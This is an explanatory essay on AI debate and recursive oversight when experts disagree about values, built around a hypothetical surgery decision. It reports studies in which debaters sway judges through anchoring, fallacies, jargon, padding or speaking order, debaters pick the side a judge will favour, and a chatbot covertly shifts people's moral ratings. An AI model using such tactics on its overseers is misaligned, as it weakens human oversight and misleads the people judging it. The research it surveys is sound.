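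Li and colleagues give the example of a claim that counts as true if most published papers in a field support it. Suppose the proponent reports that two-thirds of the papers do. If the claim is false, the proponent must have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those reported as supporting it. Checking one of those at random therefore has at least a one in four chance of exposing a lie. But if the proponent reports that 50 papers out of 99 support the claim, a single misreported paper could reverse the result, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. The protocol rules out arguments that depend this heavily on a single paper.

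Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 in the example with two-thirds of the papers. If an argument has *d* levels, one debate catches a false claim with a probability of at least 1/ρ^*d*, and enough repeated debates catch it almost certainly. They also prove that no other protocol can do substantially better with the same breakdown while the judge remains a black box. They think further progress will require relaxing that assumption, although nobody can inspect human judgement the way they can read code.

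### One debate, three judges

Suppose two perfect debaters argue about the woman's operation in front of expert A. One answers "operate" and the other "do not operate". Neither gains by disputing the arithmetic or the forecast, which A accepts. The only question left to argue about, and so the leaf question, is whether 0.1 + 0.3*w* is greater than *b*, where *w* is the worth of a year in full-time care and *b* is the burden of the operation. For A the two sides are 0.34 and 0.1, so A answers yes and the debater who answered "operate" wins.

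With another expert as the judge, the debaters can make exactly the same statements and the verdict changes.

| Judge | 0.1 + 0.3*w* | *b* | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | 0.1 | Operate |
| B | 0.16 | 0.2 | Do not operate |
| C | 0.04 | 0.1 | Do not operate |

Nobody lied in any of these debates, so it makes no difference here whether lies are hard to defend.

The theorem holds for each judge separately. H is part of the formula, so replacing A's H with C's gives a different problem with its own correct answer. For a problem that has a right answer, the theorem shows that some judge exists with whom perfect debaters will find it. But a hospital has three judges and doesn't know which of them, if any, fits the right answer. Citing the theorem to defend A's verdict would therefore assume that A is right about *w*.

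An argument can be short and stable by the October 2026 protocol's measure and still depend on a contested value. For example, the protocol would not reject the argument for surgery as too sensitive. If the argument has three premises (the forecast is right, *w* is at least 0.5, and *b* is at most 0.2) and fails whenever any of them fails, ρ is 3, which is lower than in the example about published papers. The opponent picks each premise one time in three. When it picks the premise about *w*, A upholds it, but B and C reject it.

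Real judges' verdicts are less fixed than an oracle's. An undecided judge might move towards surgery after hearing about a care-home resident who enjoys her grandchildren's visits, and away from it after hearing about another who no longer recognises hers. Both descriptions could be accurate. Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion at several points in a debate. They say the method isn't working if every new statement still swings the judge at the end. This check would detect a judge who can't decide about *w*, but A and C would both pass it because each would settle quickly, even though they would reach opposite verdicts.

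Irving and colleagues also worry about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already believes its conclusion. They suggest taking a majority vote among several judges, or giving more weight to good judges, who might be identified by comparing them with the majority. These methods make sense when judges make scattered mistakes about facts. But comparing judges with the majority on *w* would rate A as the worst of the three merely because B and C both oppose the operation.

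### Judges who are sometimes wrong

The three experts can also fit into the theory as one judge who sometimes makes mistakes. Two recent lines of work allow for such a judge.

In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) consider debaters who face a series of questions and must learn what is right from the judge's verdicts, without ever seeing the correct answers. If the judge is always right, the best deterministic strategy makes at most *d* mistakes, where *d* depends on the problem and is unrelated to the depth of an argument. The researchers then let the judge give a wrong verdict in *k* rounds, and constructed problems on which the number of mistakes grows in proportion to *k* times *d*. Leaving constants aside, if *d* is 10, each extra wrong verdict can cause ten extra mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the labels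 themselves, each extra wrong label would eventually add about one.

These are worst cases, and the proof applies to debaters who cooperate to learn faster, so real training may be less affected. Lechner and colleagues also give a randomised strategy that makes at most 16*kd* mistakes on average for any problem of this kind with a finite *d*. Cooperation can greatly reduce mistakes even with a perfect judge. In one of their examples, debaters who oppose each other can be wrong in half of all rounds, while cooperating debaters are wrong at most once.

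In this model, a verdict is wrong if it differs from that of a single true judge. If A, B and C take turns judging patients like the woman, someone has to choose the true judge before anyone can count the errors. Two-thirds of the verdicts are wrong if A is the true judge, but only A's third are wrong if C is.

Geoffrey Irving proposed a different model in 2025. It deals with systematic errors, which don't average out when you ask the same question again. He assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, and that nobody knows which ones. The proponent tries to prove a statement and the opponent tries to block the proof. To allow for the judge's errors, the opponent may mark some questions in advance. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to the judge, the opponent can replace the judge's answer with any other. The limit on marking is

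Pr(*R*(*x*) = 1) ≤ ε,

where *x* is a question drawn at random from a distribution μ, and *R*(*x*) = 1 means that the opponent has marked it. If both debaters are perfect players, the proponent can win only with an argument that survives every possible set of errors of this size.

A list of all the marked questions would be too long to write out. Irving's solution is to freeze a copy of the opponent and ask it, for each question separately, whether to reject the judge's answer. To check that the copy stays within the limit, one samples questions from μ and counts how many of the judge's answers the copy rejects.

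Choosing μ is difficult. Irving distinguishes the natural distribution of questions people normally answer from the distribution that the debate induces, which consists of the leaf questions that trained debaters bring to the judge. Debaters might steer towards strange questions that people almost never face, so a judge who is wrong on 1% of ordinary questions could be wrong on most of the leaves. Developers can always observe the induced distribution by running the debaters, but they may not know the natural one.

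Irving's model is about error. It has two further consequences when people disagree about values, though these are inferences from the model that he does not make himself.

First, value disputes can be rare overall and still make up most of the questions that debates leave to the judge. Suppose a hospital's AI adviser receives 10,000 questions, and the experts would agree on all but 100. In the 9,900 agreed cases, strong debaters will mostly give the same answer, or one will resign early because no judge would side with it. In the other 100, the debaters will go straight to how much weight each value should get, which is where the experts disagree. Most of the questions the judge has to decide will then be contested, even though the experts agree 99% of the time. A survey that found 99% agreement would therefore be very weak evidence of how much the verdicts depend on the choice of judge.

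The rewriting rule also leaves both "operate" and "do not operate" unproved. Suppose ε is 1% and a proponent tries to prove to A that surgery is better. The leaf question about *w* and *b* is one among thousands, so the opponent can mark it and change A's yes to a no. If another proponent tries to prove to C that surgery is not better, the opponent can mark the same question and change C's answer too. Neither statement has a proof, whichever expert judges. If μ includes only the leaf questions of this one debate, however, the contested question is far more than 1% of the total. The opponent then cannot mark it, and the verdict again depends on which expert judges.

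An adviser that reported "neither option is established" would be more honest than one that presented A's verdict as a finding. But the rule also gives that result when the experts agree. Under the more favourable forecast, A, B and C would all choose surgery. The opponent could still mark the leaf question and change their yes to a no, because the limit applies only to how many answers it changes, so the replacements can be ones nobody believes. A factual conclusion that depends on a single reading of a scan would fail in the same way. It might fail even with several pieces of evidence, since everything relevant to one patient could be a tiny share of the questions in μ.

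One possible repair is to let the opponent substitute only an answer that one of the experts gives. Under the original forecast, both options would remain unproved, because the opponent could use C's answer against surgery and A's answer in favour of it. Under the favourable forecast, surgery would win, since none of the three experts answers no. This rule matches Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of parity and has the same weakness, which is that someone has to decide whose rankings count. If the hospital listened only to A, surgery would win under both forecasts.

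Choosing ε is also hard because many leaf questions have no agreed answer to check the judge against. For a factual question, a developer can give a larger team more time and compare its answers with the ordinary judge's to see how often the judge was wrong. The team might find that A and C have misunderstood what full-time care involves. But if A and C understand it and still disagree, the developer can't count errors until someone decides whose weights are correct.

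### Can a debater argue that the options are incomparable?

Irving and colleagues thought from the start that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in a picture and still doubt that it works for complex moral questions. In particular, they asked whether arguments could move people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They suggested testing whether longer debates reduce bias on a subject where people tend to give biased answers on their own. This would be a good test of whether debate can correct a moral mistake, but it needs a case in which the researchers already know what the mistake is.

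Later work by the same researchers and their colleagues also depends on the judge. Irving and Askell noted in 2019 that human ratings mix facts with values, and Lechner and colleagues cite them among the critics of the assumption that human judges are infallible. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Marie_DB and colleagues, 2025) describes what it would take for debate to solve outer alignment, the problem of rewarding an AI system for the behaviour people want. The requirements include "good human input", a solution to obfuscated arguments, and guarantees that training explores enough of the possible behaviour. In the woman's case, a hospital would first have to decide whether A's input or C's counted as good.

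Some critics doubt that methods like these can succeed. In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about AI alignment. According to *Transcript* (gustaf, 2026), Yudkowsky began by suggesting that aligning superhuman AI is beyond current human institutions and anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. Even if Irving is right, someone still has to choose the judge.

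The 2018 proposal contains one rule that could help with contested values. Debaters may argue that a question is too hard to answer, and Irving and colleagues want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that the admission is justified. Sometimes the debaters can test this. Suppose one of them says that a game will take more than 100 moves to settle. They can play it, with one trying to win quickly and the other trying to delay. If the game ends within 100 moves, the admission was unjustified.

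Irving and colleagues extend the rule to options that are hard to compare. In the holiday example, a debater could argue that nobody can answer confidently because Bali and Alaska are too different. To defeat this argument, the opponent has to find an advantage of Bali that the judge considers comparable with every advantage of Alaska. So a debate about the operation could have a third answer, that neither option is better.

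The judge, however, decides whether the options are incomparable. A has definite views about life in full-time care and finds surgery clearly better, while C is just as sure that surgery is worse. A debater who called the options incomparable would lose in front of either of them. This third answer can win only if the judge personally finds the choice hard, so three confident experts who disagree with one another might each reject it.

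Irving and colleagues point out that debate becomes useless if the winning strategy is always to plead ignorance. Developers would notice that failure, but they might miss the opposite one, in which a debater should admit ignorance but doesn't, and its opponent can't win by pointing this out. Confident judges make this failure more likely when the dispute is about values, because they reward definite answers.

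A hospital could avoid part of the problem by asking the judge whether informed and reasonable people would choose differently because they weigh a year in full-time care differently, instead of asking which option is better. A and C could both answer yes without giving up their own views. They might still disagree about who counts as reasonable, but the debaters could at least argue about that openly, with evidence about how patients and families choose.

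## What happened when contested questions were put to debate?

If the theory is right, the judge's existing view of life in full-time care will determine the outcome of a debate about the woman's operation. Few experiments have tested anything like this. Researchers usually run debates on questions with known answers so they can count how often the judge is right. Fewer studies use disputed factual claims, such as those about COVID-19, or moral questions on which people disagree.

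### The single adviser as a baseline

Researchers usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which one AI system, the consultant, argues for a single answer and the judge can ask it questions. The researchers assign the answer at random, so when there are two possible answers, a judge who always trusts the consultant will be right half the time. In a variant called open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend, as an ordinary chatbot does.

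On questions with known answers, debate has a mixed record. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues let debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see, and judges did better with debate than with consultancy. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found in a similar set-up that human judges got up to 88% of answers right, and that judges were more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive. But Zachary Kenton and colleagues, also in 2024, found that debate without a hidden text didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped people with unfamiliar questions about science and technology but didn't reliably help AI judges.

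Much of debate's success may come from giving the debaters a hidden text with facts to pass on. In the woman's case, the debaters have no passage to quote on what a year in full-time care is worth.

Consultancy is also a weak baseline. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that beating it may only show that hearing both sides is better than hearing just the wrong side half the time. Open consultancy is harder to beat because current models usually choose the right answer. According to *Confirmation bias*, no known published test had shown any oversight protocol beating open consultancy with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant.

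When experts disagree about values, researchers can still assign the consultant a side at random, but they can't tell in which half of the sessions the consultant argued for the wrong side.

### Disputed facts about COVID-19

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with strong prior beliefs. The judges were 34 Americans with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, who assessed whether specific claims were true, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks. Experts had checked all 121 claims against scientific papers. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, played the debaters and the consultants, and the judges could question them over three rounds. DARPA's In the Moment programme paid for part of the work.

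The judges answered once before each session and again afterwards. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

| Judges' views | Protocol | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate improved both mainstream judges and sceptics by about 7 points, while consultancy made the mainstream judges worse and the sceptics somewhat better. Among sceptics, debate beat consultancy by only 4.7 points, which could easily be chance with about 220 sessions of each kind. The paper's main text reports no significant difference (p = 0.2), although a figure caption gives p < 0.01 for the same comparison. The evidence that debate had a bigger advantage among mainstream judges than among sceptics is also weak (p = 0.13 in a statistical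 model that allowed for each person judging many claims).

In the consultancy sessions, a single adviser changed many judges' minds. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, only 39.5% of the mainstream judges who had started with the right answer still had it at the end, compared with 60.9% of such sceptics. Consultants who argued for the right answer were more persuasive, and won over 77.5% of the mainstream judges and 72.1% of the sceptics who had started out wrong. So arguing for the truth gave consultants some advantage even without an opponent. But mainstream judges still went from right to wrong in 22.9% of all consultancy sessions, compared with 8.6% of all debate sessions.

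These claims are all factual, though people's politics may influence whether they believe them. The study therefore supports using debate on the factual part of a dispute, even when the judges have taken sides. If the three experts had started with different forecasts for the 82-year-old, for example, a debate might have brought their forecasts closer together. But the study gives no reason to expect that debate would improve anyone's view of what a year in full-time care is worth.

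### Rhetoric, speaking order and deference

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's habits of mind. In October 2026, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with four detective stories. One AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's speeches using one of four techniques:

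- anchoring, which relies on the pull of whatever the judge hears first;
- logical fallacies, such as false dilemmas;
- jargon that adds no substance;
- extra length.

They produced 68 debates, of which 64 contained a manipulation. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit.

On average, the manipulation moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.9 to 14.2. If two sides were otherwise evenly matched, a side would win about 59% of the time when it used one of these techniques and about 41% when its opponent did. The estimates for the individual techniques ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant alone. The study was too small to show which techniques work.

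Liu and colleagues also screened each manipulated debate with six AI models, and regenerated it unless at least one model moved towards the manipulated side and none moved away. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of manipulations that had already swayed at least one AI model, and typical ones might have less effect. But training a debater to win also selects for whatever sways judges. The researchers told their models which techniques to use, so the study doesn't show whether models would learn them unprompted.

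Some participants resisted the manipulation. The 88 people who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Among those who explained their verdicts, people who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others, though they may just have been more careful readers. If focusing on physical evidence does protect people, judges of a value dispute have less protection, because no such evidence can show how bad dependence would be. But people may hold their values more firmly than a guess about a fictional thief. We can't tell from the study which effect is larger.

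Speaking order seemed to matter even more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order, with that side first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may just be due to two of the mysteries being easier.

*Confirmation bias* is about a different weakness, trusting the AI system too much. In its main experiment, 106 people answered 48 questions each about surgery, contract law, evidence law and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they saw an answer from GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right, and then spent about 20 minutes looking for evidence online. Half also got research suggestions from the same model.

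The suggestions didn't help. People who had them were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for people without them and 75% for GPT-4 alone. After their research, people in both groups became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Several explained that they had found nothing to contradict it.

The main experiment tested open consultancy rather than debate, and every question had a correct answer. A smaller preliminary experiment included short debates, in which an AI model gave one argument for each answer. People who saw these debates were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for people who only chatted with the model and 75% for the model alone.

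Treating a lack of objections as support could do more harm when the advice depends on values. Someone who checks a forecast thoroughly will probably find out if it is badly wrong. But someone who checks the advice to operate on the woman may confirm every fact in it and find nothing against it, because the advice rests on A's view of full-time care, and no fact contradicts that view or C's.

### What AI judges do with questions that split people

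The three studies above tested questions of fact. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest test on questions that evidence may not settle. The researchers collected ten datasets containing about 900 questions on which people disagree. One is whether doctors should perform a procedure that would paralyse one patient to save four others from paralysis. Others are whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music, and whether parallel universes exist. Where the researchers knew how people had answered, they generally kept questions on which no more than 70% chose the same side.

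Five language models served as answerers, judges and debaters. As answerers, they could agree, disagree or call the question debatable. As judges, they read a statement for each side and either picked a winner, with ties allowed, or gave each side a score. In the debates, two copies of a model argued for three rounds, and a third copy chose a winner or declared a tie. The measure of neutrality was the share of neutral answers or ties.

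The models were mostly neutral when answering questions but much less neutral when comparing two statements. On moral dilemmas, controversial issues, matters of taste and unsolved scientific questions, nearly all of them took sides more often after a debate than when answering questions. Exceptions included a small Llama model, which became more neutral about cultural norms after debates.

The researchers then had one model judge debates between copies of another. The share of ties depended on which model judged and hardly at all on which model debated. If the same held in the woman's case, a hospital could replace its debaters with much better ones and see little change in how often the judge calls the choice open.

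These findings have several limits.

- No people judged the debates, so the results describe AI judges only.
- The models date from 2023 and 2024, and today's are far more capable. The results may not hold for them.
- The models' neutrality as answerers was partly a product of the menu. When the researchers asked one model for an open-ended answer, without offering neutrality as an option, it often took a side.
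- Only some of the questions are about values. Whether parallel universes exist is a factual question that nobody can answer yet, and a judge who declares a winner there is making a different mistake from one who settles a moral dilemma by fiat.

Radharapu and colleagues also accept that neutrality is sometimes the wrong response. Countries disagree about whether drinking alcohol should be legal, but a developer may reasonably want a model to follow the law where it operates. An adviser that calls everything debatable would get a perfect score on their measure but would not help the woman's family.

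*Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (Sachdeva and van Nuenen, 2025) used somewhat newer models and only everyday moral disputes. The researchers took the 1,000 posts that most divided commenters on a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash discussed each post for up to four rounds, trying to agree on who was to blame. This was not debate in Irving's sense, because no judge picked a winner and, by default, the researchers instructed the models to find the correct verdict rather than to win.

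The results depended heavily on whether a model saw the other's answer before giving its own. When two models answered at the same time, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in 3.1% of its discussions with Claude and 0.6% of those with Gemini, while Claude and Gemini changed theirs in 28% to 41% of discussions. When the models took turns, GPT-4.1 became easily influenced. It and Claude agreed in the first round nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only about 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did.

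When all three models took turns, they reached agreement on almost every dilemma, although the researchers had chosen the posts because people disagreed about them. If a hospital took agreement between several AI advisers as a sign of sound moral judgement, it could be wrong, because the speaking order may have produced the agreement. The researchers ran each discussion only once, so they couldn't say how often the same models would reach a different verdict if the discussion were repeated.

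### Do debaters argue better for what they believe?

Irving and colleagues hoped that honesty would win debates because lies are hard to defend. Researchers can't look up the answer to a moral question to see which side is lying, so Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, checked whether a debater was defending the position it had taken when asked directly. They began with 300 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, and asked four AI models each one five times. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. The four models debated these in pairs, and a fifth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, judged.

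All four debaters won more often when they argued for their own earlier position. Carro and colleagues see this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler possible explanation is that the debaters tend to share the judge's moral leanings, because AI models learn from similar material. A debater arguing for its own view would then often win because the judge already leaned that way.

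Whichever models argued, the judge chose the same side of a given question in 77.7% of consultancy sessions, 84.5% of debates with simultaneous speeches and 85.9% of debates in which the models took turns. Random choices would score about 60% on a measure like this, because one side always gets at least half. Carro and colleagues suspect that the judge's prior beliefs played a large part. But some of the dilemmas were fairly one-sided, so on those the judge may have been responding to better arguments.

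Even if debaters are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe, this would help only if their beliefs were right. If both debaters had adopted expert A's view of full-time care, they would argue well for surgery and badly against it. The judge might then conclude from the lopsided debate that the case for surgery was stronger.

Debaters may also tell judges what they want to hear. Before some debates, the researchers told a debater that the judge's views conflicted with its own, then let it choose a side. The models tended to choose the side the judge would favour, but they rarely abandoned their own position when they were given no description of the judge. If debaters can choose their answers and know that A will judge, both may answer "operate", and A will never hear the other case.

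Speaking order mattered, as it did with Liu's detective stories, but in the opposite direction. When the AI models took turns, the judge favoured whoever spoke second in five of the six pairings. Letting both sides speak at the same time and presenting their speeches in both orders reduces this problem.

### One adviser and people's moral views

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a study by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), people rather than AI models judged moral questions. The setup resembles consultancy, but the study did not compare it with debate. At the University of Hong Kong, 53 young adults rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. They then discussed four cases with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings, and four others with a chatbot that avoided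 moral topics.

The first chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up. Among the 47 people who came back two weeks later, the average rating for cases where it had pushed ratings down went from 7.5 before the conversation to 7.0 just after and 6.8 at the follow-up. For cases where it had pushed ratings up, the average among 26 people went from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings of the other cases hardly changed. Participants found the two chatbots about equally convincing, so they probably hadn't noticed the attempt to influence them.

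Some of this may be drift, because extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people rate something again, and the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. Teng and colleagues report that their checks ruled this out. The stable average in the comparison cases is weaker evidence against drift than it seems, because those cases included both high and low ratings, which would drift in opposite directions and cancel out.

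Current AI systems may be more persuasive than those in most of these studies. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) found that AI could change attitudes more effectively than skilled human persuaders, including elite debaters. An equally skilled opponent might cancel out one-sided pressure on a judge's values, as debate seems to have done for facts about COVID-19, but none of these experiments tested that. The moral debates had AI judges or no judge, and the people who changed their moral ratings had heard only one side.

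### How to score a debate without an agreed answer

Most debate experiments report judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the right answer. In the case of the 82-year-old, someone would have to decide whether A or C is right about full-time care before accuracy could be calculated. If 70% of judges chose surgery after a debate, accuracy would be 70% under A's view and 30% under C's.

Accuracy can mislead even when the answer is known. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a protocol in which the AI system picks an answer and the judge always believes it. Because current models are usually right about questions they can answer, this protocol would beat real oversight on accuracy, although it involves no oversight at all. They propose measuring how much a protocol rewards telling the truth. Their agent score difference is

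ASD = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false),

where *p*(true) is the probability the judge gives the true answer after an AI system has argued for it, and *p*(false) is the probability the judge gives the false answer after a system has argued for that instead. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the difference is about 0.29, so honesty pays.

This measure is better for facts but has the same problem with values. Suppose a judge assigns a probability of 0.8 to surgery after hearing the case for it, and 0.6 to no surgery after hearing the case against it. The protocol scores 0.29 if A's answer counts as true and −0.29 if C's does. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that protocols that do well in such experiments may work only where a true answer is available.

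Liu's detective study already contains one replacement. Its 8.6-point shift measures movement towards the manipulated side, whether that side accused the culprit or an innocent suspect, so the researchers could have calculated it without knowing who did it. The same design would work for the woman's operation. Researchers could add jargon or padding to one side's case, then to the other's, and see how far the verdicts move. A good protocol would keep that movement small.

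They could also rerun the debate with the speaking order reversed, the question reworded or different debaters. If the verdict keeps changing, something other than the judge's values is deciding it. This resembles the earlier test of whether similar cases get consistent verdicts. But a consistent verdict alone proves little, because a judge who would choose surgery whatever anyone said would also be consistent.

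Researchers can still check whether the judge understands the facts. They could ask how many survivors of the operation will need full-time care and whether the patient left any instructions. Rahman's method would need little change here. Researchers would record the judge's answers before and after the debate, then count how many correct answers were lost and how many were gained. A protocol partly succeeds if A and C still disagree about surgery but are both correct about the forecast.

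Another possible measure is whether the debate identifies what the experts disagree about. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI models examine the evidence together and either agree or isolate the crux of their dispute, instead of trying to win. Non-expert AI judges were then right 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after ordinary debate. That test used questions with known answers, but researchers could also test whether the judge can identify the crux. They could write cases like the woman's, in which they know that the disagreement depends entirely on *w*, the worth of a year in full-time care, and *b*, the burden of the operation. A debate would succeed if the judge could name both afterwards, and fail if the judge thought the experts disagreed about survival rates.

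Radharapu and colleagues also suggest comparing a judge's verdicts with the spread of human answers. They use Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures the distance between two distributions on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (nothing in common). On questions with known human answers, the more decisive AI judges were further from the human spread. In the invented case, one expert in three would operate. A judge who always says no would be at a distance of about 0.19. One who says yes at random a third of the time would be at 0, the best possible score, despite deciding the woman's treatment by chance. The measure makes more sense for an adviser that reports how experts divide than for one that has to recommend something.

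Carro and colleagues' 2025 study gives a reason for caution about using ratings of argument quality as an easier substitute. Debaters won less often when they argued against their own positions, yet another AI model rated their arguments as clearer and more relevant in those cases. A protocol that rewarded high ratings could favour arguments that neither persuade the judge nor reflect what the debater would otherwise say.

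The hardest result to score is a change in the judge's values. Suppose A enters the debate with a *w* of 0.8 and leaves with 0.2. Perhaps A learned how short life usually is after someone becomes fully dependent, or perhaps one debater told a moving story. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving a second group of judges the same facts in a plain list, without a debate. If *w* falls as far in that group, the facts probably explain the change. If it falls only among those who heard the debate, the debaters' arguments or rhetoric must have caused the change, and someone would have to read the transcript to judge which.

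## What goes wrong when a value question is split into parts?

A debate follows one line of argument down to a single leaf question. In recursive oversight, people or AI systems answer every part of a question, and someone combines the answers. The hope is that a person can answer each leaf question reliably, which would make the combined answer reliable too. In the case of the 82-year-old woman, A, B and C disagree on some of the leaf questions. Combining their answers can also produce advice that most of them reject.

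### Iterated amplification

Christiano and colleagues begin with a person, H, and an untrained AI system, X. Training consists of four processes that run side by side:

1. H takes a question and asks X a series of smaller ones, then combines X's answers into an answer to the original question.
2. A second model learns to imitate H, both in choosing the smaller questions and in combining the answers.
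3. The imitator takes H's place and works with X to answer many more questions.
4. X learns to give those answers directly, without asking any smaller questions.

At first X answers at random, so it can learn only what H can answer alone. Once X can handle simple questions, H can break slightly harder ones into simple pieces, and X learns those answers too. H working with several copies of X always does a little better than X alone, which gives X something to learn from. If all goes well, X eventually approximates the work of an enormous team of copies of H.

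Christiano and colleagues tested this on five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-written algorithm replaced H. X learned almost as quickly as it would have from the correct answers, and it needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to split a question, depending on the problem. Because an algorithm did the splitting, the experiments don't show whether people can split real problems usefully. They also don't show what happens when people disagree, because the correct answers to these problems don't depend on anyone's values.

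Christiano and colleagues also work through a realistic example, a choice between two designs for a public transit system. H asks which design is more useful, what each would cost and what could go wrong, and splits each of these questions further. They say that combining the answers requires value judgements, such as which risks to accept, and they hope X will learn these along the way.

But value judgements also appear among the smallest questions. To work out the total cost, H has to trade off immediate costs against distant ones, and this splits into three further questions. An economist could answer two of them, which are about interest rates and the returns on other uses of the money. The third is about "our intrinsic time preferences", meaning how much more we care about the present than the future. People who agree about all the costs can disagree about that, and it isn't clear whose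 preferences "our" refers to.

Christiano and colleagues think copies of X are easier to coordinate than a human team, partly because nobody has to manage conflicting preferences among the copies. That is reasonable when one person plays H. If A, B and C share that role, their conflicting preferences enter through their answers.

### Recursive reward modelling

Leike and colleagues start from a reward model, which learns from a person's feedback to score how good an outcome is. An AI agent then learns by trial and error to earn high scores. The person only has to judge results, so the method suits tasks that are easier to judge than to do.

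Leike and colleagues apply the method repeatedly to tasks that are too hard for a person to judge unaided. The person trains a first agent on a task they can judge. That agent then helps them judge the work of a second, more capable agent, which helps with a third, and so on. Each helper's task has to be simpler and narrower than the task it helps to judge. The person leaves more of the detailed work to the helpers at each step. Leike and colleagues don't know whether small mistakes by early agents would grow into larger ones later.

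The split also has to cover every aspect of the result, because the new agent may push an unassessed aspect in any direction. Leike and colleagues suggest having one agent propose a way to split the evaluation and another point out what the split leaves out. This could work well for a forecast, where a missing risk is recognisable, but experts may disagree about whether an evaluation of values is missing anything. For example, a critic might object that nobody has assessed how the operation would affect the woman's family, and A might reply that this effect shouldn't count.

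Leike and colleagues accept that judging is not always easier than doing. A yes-or-no answer, for example, gives the judge little to examine, so they suggest also asking for an explanation, which is usually easier to check than to write. "Operate" is a yes-or-no answer, and an explanation would help B see that it is based on a lighter burden than B would assume, but B would still disagree.

### Parts that stay fuzzy

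In May 2026, Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute questioned whether splitting a task into parts works when the task requires judgement. They place tasks on a scale from crisp, such as proving a theorem, to fuzzy, such as deciding what a research paper implies, where reasonable experts may disagree. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can recognise a picture of a bus even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes it one.

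When someone splits a difficult fuzzy task, some of the parts will probably be fuzzy too. Bowkis and colleagues give an example from AI safety, where a judge has to decide how relevant an experiment on one model is to whether another model is scheming. Experts may disagree about this, so Bowkis and colleagues object to relying on one person's judgement of each part.

Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting is useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they leave open how often this is true in AI safety research. In the woman's case, the parts that concern values don't seem any easier to judge. The experts are divided two to one on whether to operate and on each of the two value questions behind that decision.

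Their other objection concerns correlated uncertainty, where several conclusions may be wrong for the same reason. Suppose three studies support the woman's forecast, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. The chance that all three mislead is one in a thousand if their errors are independent, but it could be one in ten if the errors all come from the same faulty patient records. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing protocols have no satisfactory way to combine parts whose uncertainties are correlated. Copies of an AI system make the problem worse because they share training data and tend to make the same mistakes.

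People's values are connected as well. Someone who dreads life in a nursing home may also dread weeks on a ventilator. A protocol that records only how many experts said yes to each part leaves out crucial information about whether the same experts said yes each time.

### Voting on the parts

Suppose the hospital splits the decision into two questions. P is whether a year in full-time care is worth having for this woman, and Q is whether the burden of surgery is acceptable. The hospital will operate if both answers are yes, and otherwise it won't.

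| Expert | P: is care worth having? | Q: is the burden acceptable? | Operate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

This rule is cruder than the earlier formula, under which someone who thought care slightly worse than death might still choose a very easy operation. But for each of these three experts, it gives the same answer as the formula.

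The hospital operates if the experts vote on P and Q separately, but not if they vote on the operation itself, even though none of them has reasoned badly. The results differ because A and B make up the majority for P, A and C make up the majority for Q, and only A belongs to both.

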